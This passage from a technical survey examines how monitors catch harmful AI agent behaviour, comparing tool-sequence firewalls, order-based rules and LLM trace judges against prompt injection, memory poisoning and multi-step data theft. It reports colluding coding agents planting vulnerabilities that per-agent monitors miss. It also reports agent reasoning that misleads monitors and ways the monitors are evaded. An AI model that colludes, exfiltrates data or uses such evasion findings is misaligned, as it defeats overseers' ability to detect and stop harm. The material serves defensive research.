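Dang illustrates this with a customer-service agent that normally reads a ticket, writes a summary and sends an email. If an instruction planted in the ticket makes the agent email an attacker without first writing a summary, the firewall blocks the call because it has no transition from reading to emailing. If the agent writes a summary first, the firewall allows the sequence, and only the limits on the email's arguments can stop the attack.

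Each transition covers the requested call and the four calls before it. Apart from the argument limits and the removal of rare states, Praetor therefore works like a stored set of 5-grams, so it can't connect a payroll read with an external email if the agent makes four familiar calls in between.

### Results on attacks and harmless tasks

Dang tested Praetor on five agents from Agent Security Bench, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. Each agent faced five types of attack, with 1,000 attempts of each. The next table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded against the three agents with structured workflows, which handled customer service, operating-system automation and database administration. Aegis is an existing firewall that checks the content of each call and compares event frequencies with a seven-day baseline.

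| Defence | All attacks | Data theft in several steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 89.5% |
| Aegis | 12.8% | 35.0% |
| Praetor | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Praetor and Aegis | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Praetor did worse on agents with more open-ended tasks. Attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against a travel planner with 32 tools and 12.6% of the time against a research agent with 64. Even data theft in several steps succeeded 4.5% and 6.8% of the time, respectively. Such agents have many legitimate ways to do a task, so the automaton has to permit more sequences.

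Part of Praetor's success did not depend on order. For the customer-service agent, 42% of the multi-step data theft attempts failed because they used a tool that the automaton did not include, so a list of permitted tools would also have stopped them. The other 58% used a permitted tool in an unfamiliar context, and this share rose to 85% for the operating-system agent, which had 45 tools. But an unfamiliar context can also be an unfamiliar combination of tools, which a monitor could detect from counts. Dang did not test a monitor that knew which tools the agent had recently used but not their order, so 58% and 85% are upper limits on what order contributed.

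The harmless traces came from ToolBench and the attacks from a different collection. This may have made the attacks easier to detect, since some may have looked unfamiliar only because the two collections differ.

The argument limits also blocked attacks. Dang attached data-theft steps to the beginnings of harmless traces to produce 1,000 attacks. Only 14 followed a permitted sequence, and the argument limits stopped them all. When Dang turned off the check on free text, the success rate of attacks through manipulated tools rose from 3.0% to 18.5%.

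When Dang replaced words in malicious arguments with synonyms, 18% of 500 variants passed the text check. Requiring an exact match for sensitive arguments, such as file paths and database queries, cut this to 0.4%, provided the operator's list of sensitive arguments was complete. However, this requirement also blocks harmless requests for files that no earlier trace contained.

The firewall added a median of 2.2 milliseconds per call for an agent with 10 tools and 2.3 milliseconds for one with 500. Computing text embeddings took most of that time.

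Praetor caused 2 of 100 tasks to fail on harmless traffic (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 7.0%). Recording 5,000 traces instead of 500 lowered the failure rate to 0.2%. Storing five earlier calls as context instead of three raised the rate to 7.1%, because the profiler discarded more sequences as rare.

Changing the agent's tools did more damage. When Dang replaced a fifth of them without updating the automaton, 24.0% of harmless tasks failed. Adding 350 human-approved sequences reduced this to 3.8%. Dang estimates the review at 8.75 hours, or 90 seconds per sequence, which leaves little time to investigate a suspicious one.

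### Memory retrieval before an email

A rule can mention order without depending on it. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) studied an attack that uses a document to trick an agent into saving a false company policy in its memory. In a later session, the agent retrieves the policy while writing a routine email and sends the message to the attacker's address.

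Leong's simplest detector flags a session if the agent retrieved something from memory before it sent an email. Across 2,520 attacked sessions with nine open-weight models and seven defence conditions, it flagged 1,879 of the 1,919 successful attacks and 40 of the 601 failed ones, for an AUROC of 0.956. A classifier with 19 features, including counts and pairs of consecutive calls, reached 0.990.

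We can test whether order contributed to the rule's score by replacing the rule with one that uses only counts and flags any session with at least one retrieval and at least one email. The two rules differ only on sessions where both actions occur and every email comes before every retrieval. Leong found that whenever both actions occurred, the first retrieval came before the first email, so the counting rule flags the same sessions and has the same AUROC. The attack fixed this order because the agent had to retrieve the attacker's address before it could use it.

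The high score also came from an easy comparison. Both groups contained only attacked sessions, and a session counted as a successful attack only if the agent sent an email to an unauthorized address. So the detector was partly recognizing whether the agent had completed the task.

Leong then gave 13 models harmless tasks, such as looking up a project deadline and emailing it to the team. Across 4,160 sessions, the classifier flagged 24.7% of those where retrieval was optional and 57.6% of those where the instructions required it. It flagged every session with a retrieval before an email and no others. Even at the lower rate, if 1% of sessions were attacks, the classifier's precision would be 3.85%, or about 25 false alarms for each attack it caught. A counting rule would flag at least as many harmless sessions. An earlier version of the paper recommended the classifier as a first filter,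 but Leong withdrew the recommendation.

The false-alarm rate also depends on how the memory tool works. In harmless sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 never retrieved anything before emailing when it had to look facts up by their exact names. When it could search by meaning, it retrieved something before emailing in 82.5% of these sessions. An operator who improves an agent's memory search could therefore cause many more false alarms without changing the monitor.

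### A harmless email in the forbidden order

Even with the recipient added, the rule can still flag many legitimate emails. Leong gave GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro legitimate tasks that involved writing to clients, suppliers or auditors. The models sent 129 such emails, and a rule against emailing an outsider after retrieving something from memory would have flagged 58 of them, or 45%.

The payroll rule has the same problem. In two more invented sessions, H and I, the office assistant reads payroll.csv, writes its manager a note with the monthly total and emails a hotel.

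| Session | Text of the email to the hotel | Payroll data in the email | Verdict of the state machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | "Please confirm our meeting room for Tuesday." | None | Block |
| I | "Please confirm our meeting room. Novak: 61,400." | A name and a salary | Block |

H and I have the same tool names, order and recipient, so no rule limited to those facts can block I and allow H. A monitor that follows data flow can compare the email with the 84 rows the agent read, and it finds a match only in I. It needs to make this comparison only when the machine is in the Exposed state. It could still miss a salary that the agent paraphrased or encoded.

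*Token-Flow Firewall* (2026) describes a monitor that inspects information before it crosses a boundary, for example when the agent sends it out, saves it to memory or passes it to a tool. The monitor checks for secrets, file paths, recipients and instructions. It also checks how trustworthy the source is and whether the owner authorized the transfer. An operator who can't log the text of emails could instead send blocked messages to a person for approval. In session H, that would delay the email but not lose it.

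### Where rules suit and where they fail

Handwritten rules work best when the operator can name the harm. They need no training data, so they can protect an agent starting with its first session, even against harms that have never happened. Their decisions are also easy to explain. The machine can log that it blocked the email at 14:30:13 because the agent had read payroll.csv at 14:30:02, whereas an anomaly score of 0.93 gives the agent's owner nothing to check.

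Automata built from harmless traces suit agents that repeat a stable workflow. They can stop harms that nobody listed, as long as the harmful calls don't match the traces. The two kinds of rule fail in different ways when circumstances change.

| Situation | Handwritten ban | Automaton built from harmless traces |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets a new tool | May miss harm done with it | Blocks harmless uses until someone approves them |
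| Nobody thought of the harm | Lets it through | Blocks it if the sequence or arguments are unfamiliar |
| The agent does open-ended tasks | May block tasks that need the forbidden order | Needs more traces and lets more attacks through |
| The agent repeats a permitted action too often | Lets it through unless the rule has a limit | Lets it through if the harmless traces contain the loop |

When a ban fails, the failure is harder to notice because it raises no alarm. In one of Leong's tests, the memory tool was called memory_search instead of recall_fact, and the classifier caught none of 38 successful attacks by GPT-4.1. An operator can prevent this by requiring someone to classify every new tool before the agent may use it. Until then, the monitor can treat the tool as both a restricted read and an external message.

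Some actions never appear in the log. Leong's classifier flagged all 39 successful attacks in which GPT-4.1 retrieved the attacker's address through a tool, but none of the 57 in which the surrounding software searched the memory and added the result to the prompt. If such searches were logged as separate events, the rule could check them.

The loop in the last row of the table needs a counter. Dang describes an agent that collects information by reading tickets 100 times, with every step permitted, and suggests limiting how many times an agent may repeat the loop.

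Open-ended agents are the hardest case because the right rule changes with the task. An assistant preparing a meeting has no reason to send the payroll to anyone, but one handling monthly salaries may have to send it to an outside accountant. No permanent rule suits both tasks, since a ban would block the salary work and an exception would leave the payroll unprotected during meeting preparation. Tiffany and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents need policies that are written for each task and track what the agent has done and learned. In their tests, such policies let agents do their work while tightly limiting what a fully hijacked agent could do.

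## Having a language model read the trace

Unlike a fixed rule, an LLM monitor can take the user's request into account, so it could allow an email containing salaries during payroll work but not during meeting preparation. It can also catch harms that nobody wrote a rule for, and it doesn't need a collection of trusted sessions.

### From a log to a verdict

An operator sets up an LLM monitor by writing a prompt that explains what to look for and includes some or all of the user's request, the agent's actions with their arguments and results, and any reasoning the agent wrote. The monitor usually returns a score with a short explanation, and some monitors also name the step where the problem began.

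Many LLM monitors score one step at a time, and the operator flags the session if any score reaches a threshold. Longer sessions are therefore more likely to be flagged wrongly. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, each independently of the others, the false-positive rate for a session of n steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 37% for the 46 calls of an average coding session. To keep the session rate at 1%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one step in 4,600. The problem is less severe if its errors cluster in the same sessions.

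A monitor that receives too little of the log can still appear to work. Mohammadi (2026) shows this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer-support desk. A script handled each request correctly, and Mohammadi then changed one step at a time to make 300 faulty traces, for example by leaving out the eligibility check before a refund. In 200 of these, the final reply to the customer stayed the same. A monitor that received only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these 200, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the correct originals just as often, so it had detected nothing. Mohammadi therefore reports paired discrimination, the share of faulty traces flagged minus the share of their originals flagged, which was zero for this monitor on these 200 traces.

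### Judging one action at a time

The simplest design passes each action to the monitor alone. It handles the actions in order, but its verdict on the session does not depend on that order. If s(c) is the score of call c, the score of the session is

max(s(c₁), …, s(cₙ))

This summary is order-invariant, however capable the language model is. Sessions A and B get the same score unless their calls differ, for example because B's email contains salaries.

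Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, tested a language-model monitor on groups of coding agents that fix several problems in the same code. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano scored each message and tool call from 0 to 1 without information about earlier steps, and the system blocked everything that scored at least 0.5. When one agent had secret instructions to plant a vulnerability, the attack succeeded in 72% of 50 runs without the monitor and in 12% with it. The order of actions was not needed here because a single edit can reveal the attack. For example, an edit that adds eval(), which runs text as code, looks suspicious by itself.

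When two agents colluded, their attacks succeeded in 30% of runs with or without the monitor, which found almost nothing to block. Hagag and colleagues explain that each agent's actions can look harmless alone, and that the vulnerability exists only when the actions are combined.

The monitor also blocked at least one action in 14 of 50 harmless runs. The agents usually recovered by trying something else, and the share of problems they fixed did not measurably change. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cut false blocks from 27 to 3, but the compromised agent's success rate rose from 12% to 30%.

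### Adding the history

A monitor can use order if it receives each action with everything before it, or if it receives the whole trace at the end. Only the first design can block an action.

Hagag and colleagues also tested a monitor with history, again using GPT-5 Nano, but it did no better. The compromised agent still succeeded in 12% of runs and the colluding agents in 34%. One likely reason for the failure against collusion is that the monitor kept a separate history for each agent, containing only that agent's own messages, so it never received both halves of the attack together. The financial firm in Kaptein and colleagues' example has the same problem with its advisory and trading agents.

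History did help in a larger comparison by Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They define a monitor by which part of the trace it receives, when it gives a score, and how it computes the score. They tested 17 configurations on about 6,200 traces with two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants an instruction in a tool result. The next table gives the AUROC of four configurations that used Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open-weight model from Google.

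| The monitor receives | It judges | Decomposition | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| All messages so far | The conversation | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| All messages so far | The agent's action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| Quotes from all messages so far | The agent's action | 0.953 | 0.990 |

The first and third rows differ mainly in whether the monitor had the history. On decomposition attacks, history raised the AUROC for all nine models tested with and without it, by 0.023 to 0.066. On prompt injection, it raised the AUROC for eight of the nine. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, fell from 0.848 to 0.814, possibly because it couldn't handle the longer prompt well.

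Long gaps between related requests make n-grams fail, but they had little effect on the Gemma monitors. When Pramod and colleagues mixed unrelated requests into the decomposition attacks, the monitors' AUROC changed by at most 0.012.

These results don't isolate the value of order, because the monitor with history received the content of earlier messages as well as their sequence, and the content alone may have been enough. A session in which an agent drafts a fake message from a company's IT department, opens an email account under a false name and collects passwords looks bad in almost any order. The benchmark is also synthetic, since another copy of Gemma wrote the agents' messages and most of the tool results.

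### Judging the conversation or the action

The second row of the table shows how much the results depend on what the monitor is asked. When it was asked about the intent of the whole conversation, it did very well on decomposition attacks but little better than guessing on prompt injection. Every prompt injection trace contained a planted instruction, including the harmless traces, in which the agent ignored it, so the conversation looked malicious in both cases. When the same model was given the same history but asked to judge what the agent did, its AUROC on prompt injection rose from 0.521 to 0.985.

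Refusals cause a similar error. Pramod and colleagues cut harmful traces off at the step where the agent first committed to something harmful, and replaced that step with a refusal. With most models, the monitor that judged the conversation rated the refusal itself 8 to 9.3 out of 10 for suspicion, presumably because a refusal that mentions fraud confirms that the requests looked fraudulent. Monitors that judged actions hardly ever flagged the refusal. But with thresholds set to flag 10% of ordinary harmless traces, most of these monitors had already flagged 28% to 48% of the traces ending in refusal because of earlier steps.

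A live monitor also has to raise the alarm at the right time. The team marked a window in each harmful trace, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the tool call that achieved the attacker's goal. In one trace, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, says at message 25 that it will send the email, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68, so an alarm at message 14 is too early.

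On decomposition attacks, even the best Gemma monitor raised its first alarm inside the window in only 50% of traces, and in 38% when the team fixed the threshold beforehand on separate harmless traces. Nearly all the other alarms came too early, though some were still reasonable. Of the 21 early alarms the team examined, 18 were about preparation, such as drafting a forged document, 2 were about steps that were already harmful, and 1 had no basis. An alarm at message 14 may suit an operator who wants to stop phishing, but it is a problem for one who wants to interrupt as little legitimate work as possible, because people also write phishing emails for security training.

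### Instructing the monitor to check each step

A monitor can see the whole trace and still use it poorly. Mohammadi gave Qwen2.5, with 14 billion parameters, every step of the support traces under two instructions. On the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, paired discrimination was 0.69 when the model was told to judge only the final reply and 1.00 when it was told to check each step against the written procedure. With the second instruction, the model flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 correct traces.

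Even with that instruction, the monitor missed most of the invented promises that Mohammadi added to the final replies in another 50 traces. Each promise was one of four sentences. The monitor flagged one of these sentences every time it appeared, but flagged the other three in only 1 of the 42 traces that contained them.

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was given the same instruction to check each step and flagged 99% of the faulty traces, but also all 100 correct ones. Testing it only on faulty traces would have hidden this failure. The larger model flagged none of the correct traces, but 100 traces are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of sessions were faulty, its precision would be 55%.

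These faults involve a missing step, a wrong tool, a wrong argument or a wrong reply. None consists of the right steps in the wrong order, so a count vector would also reveal the missing eligibility check. An operator could test whether a monitor uses order by moving the eligibility check after the refund in a correct trace and comparing the monitor's scores for the two versions.

### Training a small model to find the faulty step

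Altered traces can also serve as training data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, started from successful agent traces in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated household tasks. They made a faulty version of a trace in three steps:

1. They chose a step, preferably in the middle of the trace, and altered it.
2. A language model wrote the rest of the trace so that it followed from the alteration.
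3. They recorded the altered step as the correct answer to where the fault began.

There were three types of alteration. Some made the task fail through faulty reasoning, a wrong tool or invalid arguments. Others added a useless loop or detour to a task that still succeeded. The rest made the agent carry on when the task was impossible or already finished. Including the originals, there were 63,484 traces, half of them faulty. People who reviewed 500 of them agreed with the recorded step in 94.5% of cases.

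Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to detect faulty traces and identify the first bad step in each. They compared it with general models without this training. An answer counted as correct in the last column only if it gave the exact step and described the error in words at least loosely similar to the reference.

| Model | Average F1 on normal and faulty traces | Faulty step found |
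|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 31% | 3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B after training (TrajAD) | 82% | 54% |

In one example, a household agent cleaned the same object twice. The untrained model missed this because the task still succeeded, but the trained model flagged it. Training mattered more than size. The 8-billion-parameter model reached only 79% F1 after the same training.

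The general models in this comparison were all small, so leading models might find the faulty step more often. The trained model may also have benefited from a change in writing style, because a language model wrote everything after the altered step. That change could reveal both that a trace was faulty and where the fault began. When Liu and colleagues left household tasks out of the training, the model still found 38% of the faulty steps in those tasks, compared with 11% for an untrained model and 53% for one trained on all five areas. The change in style could explain part of this success. Mohammadi avoided the problem by replaying the altered tool calls in the simulated support desk, so that the software produced the results that followed.

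Locating the fault means the agent doesn't have to start again. TrajAD checks the trace at fixed intervals, and when it reports a fault, the system returns to the state before the faulty step and lets the agent retry. This only works if the step can be undone, so it works for editing a file but not for sending an email.

### Commands with and without the agent's reasoning

Some LLM monitors also receive the agent's reasoning, and one, AlignmentCheck, was built around it. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the reasoning helps monitors. They gave nine models control of a computer and asked them to carry out 52 harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall or installing a backdoor, and 52 requests of the kind people try on chatbots, such as writing fake news. Four models from 2024 and 2025 served as monitors: Claude 4 Sonnet,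 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The monitor gave a verdict at every step, and one flag was enough to label the task malicious.

Average recall across all monitors and agents was 77% on the computer tasks and 94% on the chatbot requests. With GPT-5 as the agent, for example, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 71% of the computer tasks and 96% of the chatbot requests. Tian and colleagues suggest that a single chatbot answer is easy to interpret, whereas each command in a long sequence is ambiguous. The two sets of requests also differ in subject, which may explain part of the gap. All 104 tasks were malicious, so the study gives no false-positive rates.

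Removing the agent's reasoning lowered average recall on the computer tasks from 77% to 65%. In one task, the user told the agent to move photos stealthily into an upload folder so that someone could steal them later. The monitor did not flag the commands alone, which create a folder and copy pictures into it, as anyone making a backup might do. It did flag them when it could also read the reasoning, which repeated the word "stealthily".

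The drop of 12 points probably overstates how much the reasoning contributed, because the monitors without reasoning also lacked the user's instruction and were tested on a different set of tasks. Tian and colleagues excluded tasks that the agent refused immediately, which left only 23 of 52 for GPT-5. Average recall fell only from 74% to 72% for the three agents that refused at most one computer task each (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2).

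An agent's reasoning can indicate the order of its actions even when the monitor lacks the earlier steps, because agents often restate what they have just done. Tian and colleagues' agents had to begin each step with a short reflection on the previous ones. But the agent's account may be misleading. In another task, an agent overloaded the processor and then shut the machine down. One monitor had only the commands and flagged this, while another that also had the reasoning took it for a legitimate stress test.

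An attacker could try to exploit this by making the agent's explanations sound harmless. Pramod and colleagues had a model rewrite the explanations in 80 flagged traces, and the planted instruction in the 40 that had one, without changing what the attack achieved. With the threshold set for 10% false positives, only one of the 80 escaped the monitor that was given the history and judged actions. A real attacker could also choose different actions, which this test did not allow.

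### What a written summary keeps

A written summary may lose the order of actions, as a count vector does, or make it explicit. "The agent opened the payroll file, emailed an outside address and saved a note" could describe session A or session B, since readers can take it as an unordered list. "The agent emailed an outside address after opening the payroll file" describes only session B. This second summary can be easier to judge than the full log, where hundreds of lines may separate the two actions.

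Tian and colleagues tried hierarchical summarization, a method Anthropic had published. A model summarizes each interaction, then combines the summaries into a report on the overall pattern, and the monitor judges that report. In tests of two monitors on one agent, this raised recall by up to 13%, and Claude 4 Sonnet gained more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tests had no harmless tasks for comparison, so it is unclear whether the summaries made the monitors more accurate or only more likely to flag any task.

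Summarizing in stages is particularly weak at catching harms that depend on order, because the model has to choose what to keep from each part of the session without access to the other parts. If the agent reads the payroll file and forty others in the first part, the model may summarize all of this as "reviewed office documents". The email in the second part then looks harmless, and no later stage can recover its connection to the payroll file.

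The last row of Pramod and colleagues' table reports a method that uses quotes instead of a summary. One model call picks out at least five passages that bear on whether the agent is suspicious, and another judges the agent from those passages and the user's first message. With Gemma, this worked as well as the full history. With Qwen3.6 27B, AUROC on decomposition attacks fell from 0.962 to 0.919. Quotes preserve the exact wording, but they preserve the order of events only if the first model keeps them in sequence. An operator can preserve the order in both quotes and summaries by requiring the step number for every action mentioned.

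### Tokens and delays

Judging each action with its history costs far more than the other designs, because the monitor processes the early part of the session again at every step. If a session has n steps of ℓ tokens each, the input comes to

ℓ + 2ℓ + … + nℓ = ℓ · n(n + 1)/2

The next table applies this to a session of 46 calls with 500 tokens each, leaving aside the monitor's instructions.

| The monitor receives | Input tokens | Can use order | Can block an action |
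|---|---|---|---|
| Each action alone | 23,000 | No | Yes |
| Each action with its history | 540,500 | Yes | Yes |
| The whole trace once | 23,000 | Yes | No |

An operator can reduce the middle figure by calling the monitor only before risky actions. Five such calls spread evenly over the session would use about 70,000 tokens.

A monitor that reasons at length before giving a score costs more to run because it produces more output tokens. Pramod and colleagues compared short and long versions of four prompts. With Gemma, long reasoning used 49 to 80 times as many output tokens and raised AUROC on decomposition attacks by 0.013 to 0.036. With Qwen3.6 27B, it used 38 to 113 times as many and lowered AUROC by 0.004 to 0.024. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three answers from the same monitor and found no measurable gain.

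Reasoning can also make a monitor fail without an error message. With its default settings, Qwen3.6 used up its output limit on reasoning before it reached a score, so the software recorded the lowest score instead. Its AUROC was 0.500 and rose to 0.967 when Pramod and colleagues turned the reasoning off. An operator can notice such a failure without knowing which traces are harmful, because the monitor produces suspiciously few distinct scores, in this case 10 instead of 303.

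Delays matter most when the agent has to wait for each verdict. In one of Hagag and colleagues' experiments, agents divided up software tasks under a time limit. Waiting for the monitor left them time for only about 40% of their turns, and the team excluded those runs. An operator can avoid most of the waiting by letting harmless-looking actions proceed and sending only the rest to the language model.

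## Measuring how much order adds

A monitor that uses order usually needs more training data or computation than one that only counts actions. An operator with labelled traces can check beforehand whether using order would catch more harmful traces. The operator can count how often harmful and harmless traces share a summary, shuffle the actions in every trace and retrain the monitor, or remove the position information from a model that uses it. Researchers have tried versions of all three tests on server logs and found that order added very little there.

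### Counting collisions

The collision test needs no model. The operator computes each labelled trace's count vector, groups traces with the same vector, and counts the harmful and harmless traces in each group.

Since a monitor that receives only the summary gives everything in a group the same verdict, it makes at least the smaller number of mistakes in every group. Its error rate therefore cannot be lower than

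E = Σ min(P(c, harmful), P(c, harmless))

The sum covers all summaries c, and P(c, harmful) is the share of all traces that are harmful and have the summary c.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 labelled sessions of the office assistant. A session is harmful if the agent emailed an outsider after reading the payroll. The numbers are invented.

| Payroll reads, outside emails, notes | Harmful | Harmless |
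|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 12 | 28 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 6 | 4 |
| (5, 3, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 1) | 0 | 560 |
| (3, 0, 1) | 0 | 388 |

The smaller numbers add up to 12 + 4 = 16, so no counting monitor can have an error rate below 1.6%. A monitor reaches this minimum by flagging only the second and third groups, which catches 8 of the 20 leaks and raises 4 false alarms.

Few operators would want that monitor, because the formula treats a missed leak and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed leak is five times as bad, the operator should multiply the harmful counts by five before taking the minimum. The first group then has a weighted harmful count of 60 and a harmless count of 28, so the monitor should flag that group too. With this change, the monitor catches all 20 leaks and raises 32 false alarms, for a precision of 38%.

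The same table gives 0.99 as the best possible AUROC for a counting monitor. It is this high because 948 of the 980 harmless sessions lack the read or the email and are easy to rule out. A counting monitor can therefore have an excellent AUROC even though 18 of the 20 leaks have the same counts as harmless sessions.

To find out how much order could help, the operator repeats the calculation with full action sequences instead of count vectors. The difference between the two minimum error rates is the most that order can add. Both calculations must use the same action vocabulary, or the difference will also include the effect of splitting or merging categories.

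This test compares traces that share a summary, so it fails when few of them do. An agent with 20 tools that makes 46 calls has about 10¹⁶ possible count vectors. If every session in the log has its own vector, the formula gives an error of zero, even if the counts are unrelated to harm. The operator should also check how many new traces have a count vector already in the log. If few do, merging similar tools or counting only the actions named in the rule will produce larger groups. Full sequences repeat even less often than count vectors, so the test tends to exaggerate the value of order.

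### Collisions in the HDFS logs

HDFS, the Hadoop Distributed File System, stores large files as blocks spread over many computers. Researchers have long used a collection of its logs to test anomaly detectors. The collection has 575,061 sessions, each containing the messages about one block, and 16,838 of the sessions are anomalous. *LLM meets ML* (2024) reports 11 types of anomaly, such as an attempt to delete a block that no longer exists.

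Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger examined six public log collections, including HDFS, in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (2024). They concluded that most anomalies in these collections are not directly related to the order of events, and that simple methods detect them well. Their counts for HDFS show that order matters little there.

| | Sessions | Distinct sequences | Distinct count vectors |
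|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 558,223 | 21,690 | 257 |
| Anomalous | 16,838 | 5,133 | 418 |
| All | 575,061 | 26,814 | 666 |

The most common count vector occurs in 300,011 normal sessions, more than half of the collection. It contains 22 events, with seven types occurring three times each and one occurring once. These events have 22!/(3!)⁷, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, possible orders. The three most common normal sequences all have this vector and differ only in whether the event that occurs once comes second, third or fourth.

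Reducing 26,814 sequences to 666 count vectors rarely gives normal and anomalous sessions the same vector. Only nine vectors occur in both, and they cover 316 anomalous sessions and 230 normal ones. Of these 316 anomalous sessions, 17 have exactly the same sequence as a normal session, so using exact order could separate at most 299 more, or 1.8% of all anomalous sessions.

A monitor that must never raise a false alarm could catch at most 98.1% of the anomalies from counts and 99.9% from exact sequences. If it may raise false alarms, it could catch every anomaly from counts alone by flagging all nine shared vectors, but it would then raise 230 false alarms among 558,223 normal sessions. By the error formula, the best counting monitor would make at most 230 mistakes in the whole collection. These limits assume a monitor that already has the label of every vector, so a real detector will do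 worse.

Landauer and colleagues also tested simple detectors, which they trained on 1% of the normal sessions.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count vectors | 99.0% | 0.25% | 0.956 |
| 2-grams | 80.4% | 0.24% | 0.854 |
| 3-grams | 93.3% | 0.59% | 0.877 |
| 2-grams and session length | 90.2% | 0.25% | 0.910 |

The n-gram detectors, which look for unfamiliar runs of events, did worse than the counter. One likely reason is that a session that stops early can consist entirely of familiar pairs. For example, 2,950 anomalous sessions consist of only the same two events, 1,643 in one order and 1,307 in the other. Both orders are anomalous, presumably because the rest of the session is missing. Adding the session's length, which is order-invariant, raised the 2-gram detector's F1 score from 0.854 to 0.910.

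*ContraLog* (Dietz, Klede and colleagues, 2026) explains why counts work so well on these logs. The system normally writes each block to three machines, so a normal session tends to contain three messages of each kind, and a missing or extra message changes the counts. In addition, 13 of the 33 event types that Landauer and colleagues distinguished never occur in a normal session, so any one of them is a warning sign on its own.

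However, comparing a counter with an n-gram detector doesn't isolate the value of order, because the two also use their data differently. Dietz and colleagues tested another counting detector on HDFS, with settings tuned on labelled examples, and its F1 score was only 0.79. Their test set had equal numbers of normal and anomalous sessions, which makes a high F1 score easier to reach, so the gap to 0.956 must come from the detector or the choice of training data. A fair test of order has to change only the detector's input.

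### Shuffling the actions within each trace

The shuffle test does this, and it also works when traces are too varied to have matching count vectors:

1. Train a sequence-aware monitor on the original traces and measure its performance on separate test traces.
2. Put the actions of every trace in random order, in both the training and the test data. Each call keeps its own arguments and result.
3. Train the same kind of monitor from scratch on the shuffled traces and test it on the shuffled test traces.
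4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with several random shuffles and compare the results with those from step 1.

The drop in the monitor's performance on shuffled traces estimates how much order contributed to that monitor. The comparison should use recall at the false-positive rate the operator can tolerate, as well as AUROC, since the previous example shows how much AUROC can hide. It also needs enough harmful traces. With only 50, catching two more raises recall by four percentage points, which could easily be chance.

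The monitor must be retrained on shuffled traces before it is tested on them. Otherwise, the test measures how much the monitor relies on familiar order rather than how much order helps it detect harm. For example, if every trusted session starts with a search, a monitor trained on the original traces would flag most shuffled sessions as unusual, whether or not the order had anything to do with harm.

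The operator also has to remove other clues to the original order, such as timestamps, step numbers, running totals and the number of input tokens, which grows during a session. Clues in text are harder to remove. If an agent writes "now that I have the payroll, I will email the accountant", a reader of the email step can tell that the agent read the payroll first.

An LLM monitor that hasn't been trained on traces needs a different version of the test. It may mistake a scrambled log for the work of a confused agent, and so rate harmless sessions as more suspicious too. The operator could instead list the calls alphabetically and explain in the prompt that their original order is unknown.

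Partial shuffling can show how much of the order a monitor needs. If shuffling within blocks of ten actions doesn't lower the monitor's performance but shuffling the whole trace does, only the rough order matters, and separate totals for each block may be enough. If shuffling within blocks of three lowers performance, the monitor depends on the order of actions close together.

If the test shows no difference, the order may contain no useful information, or the monitor may have failed to learn from it. To check whether the monitor can learn from order, the operator can add pairs like sessions A and B to the training and test data. A monitor that can't separate such pairs in the original order is unsuitable for the test.

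### Moving a message or removing it

Dietz and colleagues changed normal HDFS sessions without retraining their detector, ContraLog. The detector hides one message at a time and predicts it from the rest of the session. A message that is far from the prediction gets a high anomaly score.

Dietz and colleagues altered 2,500 normal sessions. Moving one message by one position left most scores low, but for some messages it caused a large increase. Deleting a message, duplicating one, or inserting one from another session usually raised the score a lot. A duplicate placed right after the original raised the score slightly less than one placed at random. They conclude that most messages matter for recognizing a session as normal, while their order is somewhat flexible.

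Part of this difference may come from how repetitive the sessions are. The most common HDFS sequence has 21 pairs of neighbouring events, and in 10 of them both events are of the same type. Swapping two events of the same type changes only details like the machine's address. Deleting a message, however, changes the counts and moves every later message forward by one place.

The experiment also measures only how unusual the detector rates each change. Nobody checked whether any of the altered sessions would have meant a fault in the real system. An operator who runs a similar test on agent traces should therefore relabel each altered trace with the harm rule. If moving an email from before the payroll read to after it hardly changes the score, the monitor has missed a leak, even if small score changes are reasonable for other moves.

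### Removing positions from a transformer

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, processes all parts of its input together. It normally gets their order from a positional encoding, a set of numbers added to each part to mark its place. Without this encoding, the kind of transformer that log researchers use produces the same output for every rearrangement of its input. Removing the encoding therefore makes a sequence-aware monitor order-invariant and changes almost nothing else.

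Wu, Li and Khomh ran this test in *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?* (2024), using logs from HDFS and three supercomputers, Blue Gene/L (BGL), Spirit and Thunderbird. Their transformer received each message as a vector representing its meaning. They trained one version with no information about order, one with each message's position, and one with the time elapsed since the first message. The table gives the F1 scores.

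| Logs | No order | Positions | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| BGL | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.984 |
| Spirit | 0.971 | 0.976 | 0.955 |
| Thunderbird | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.988 |

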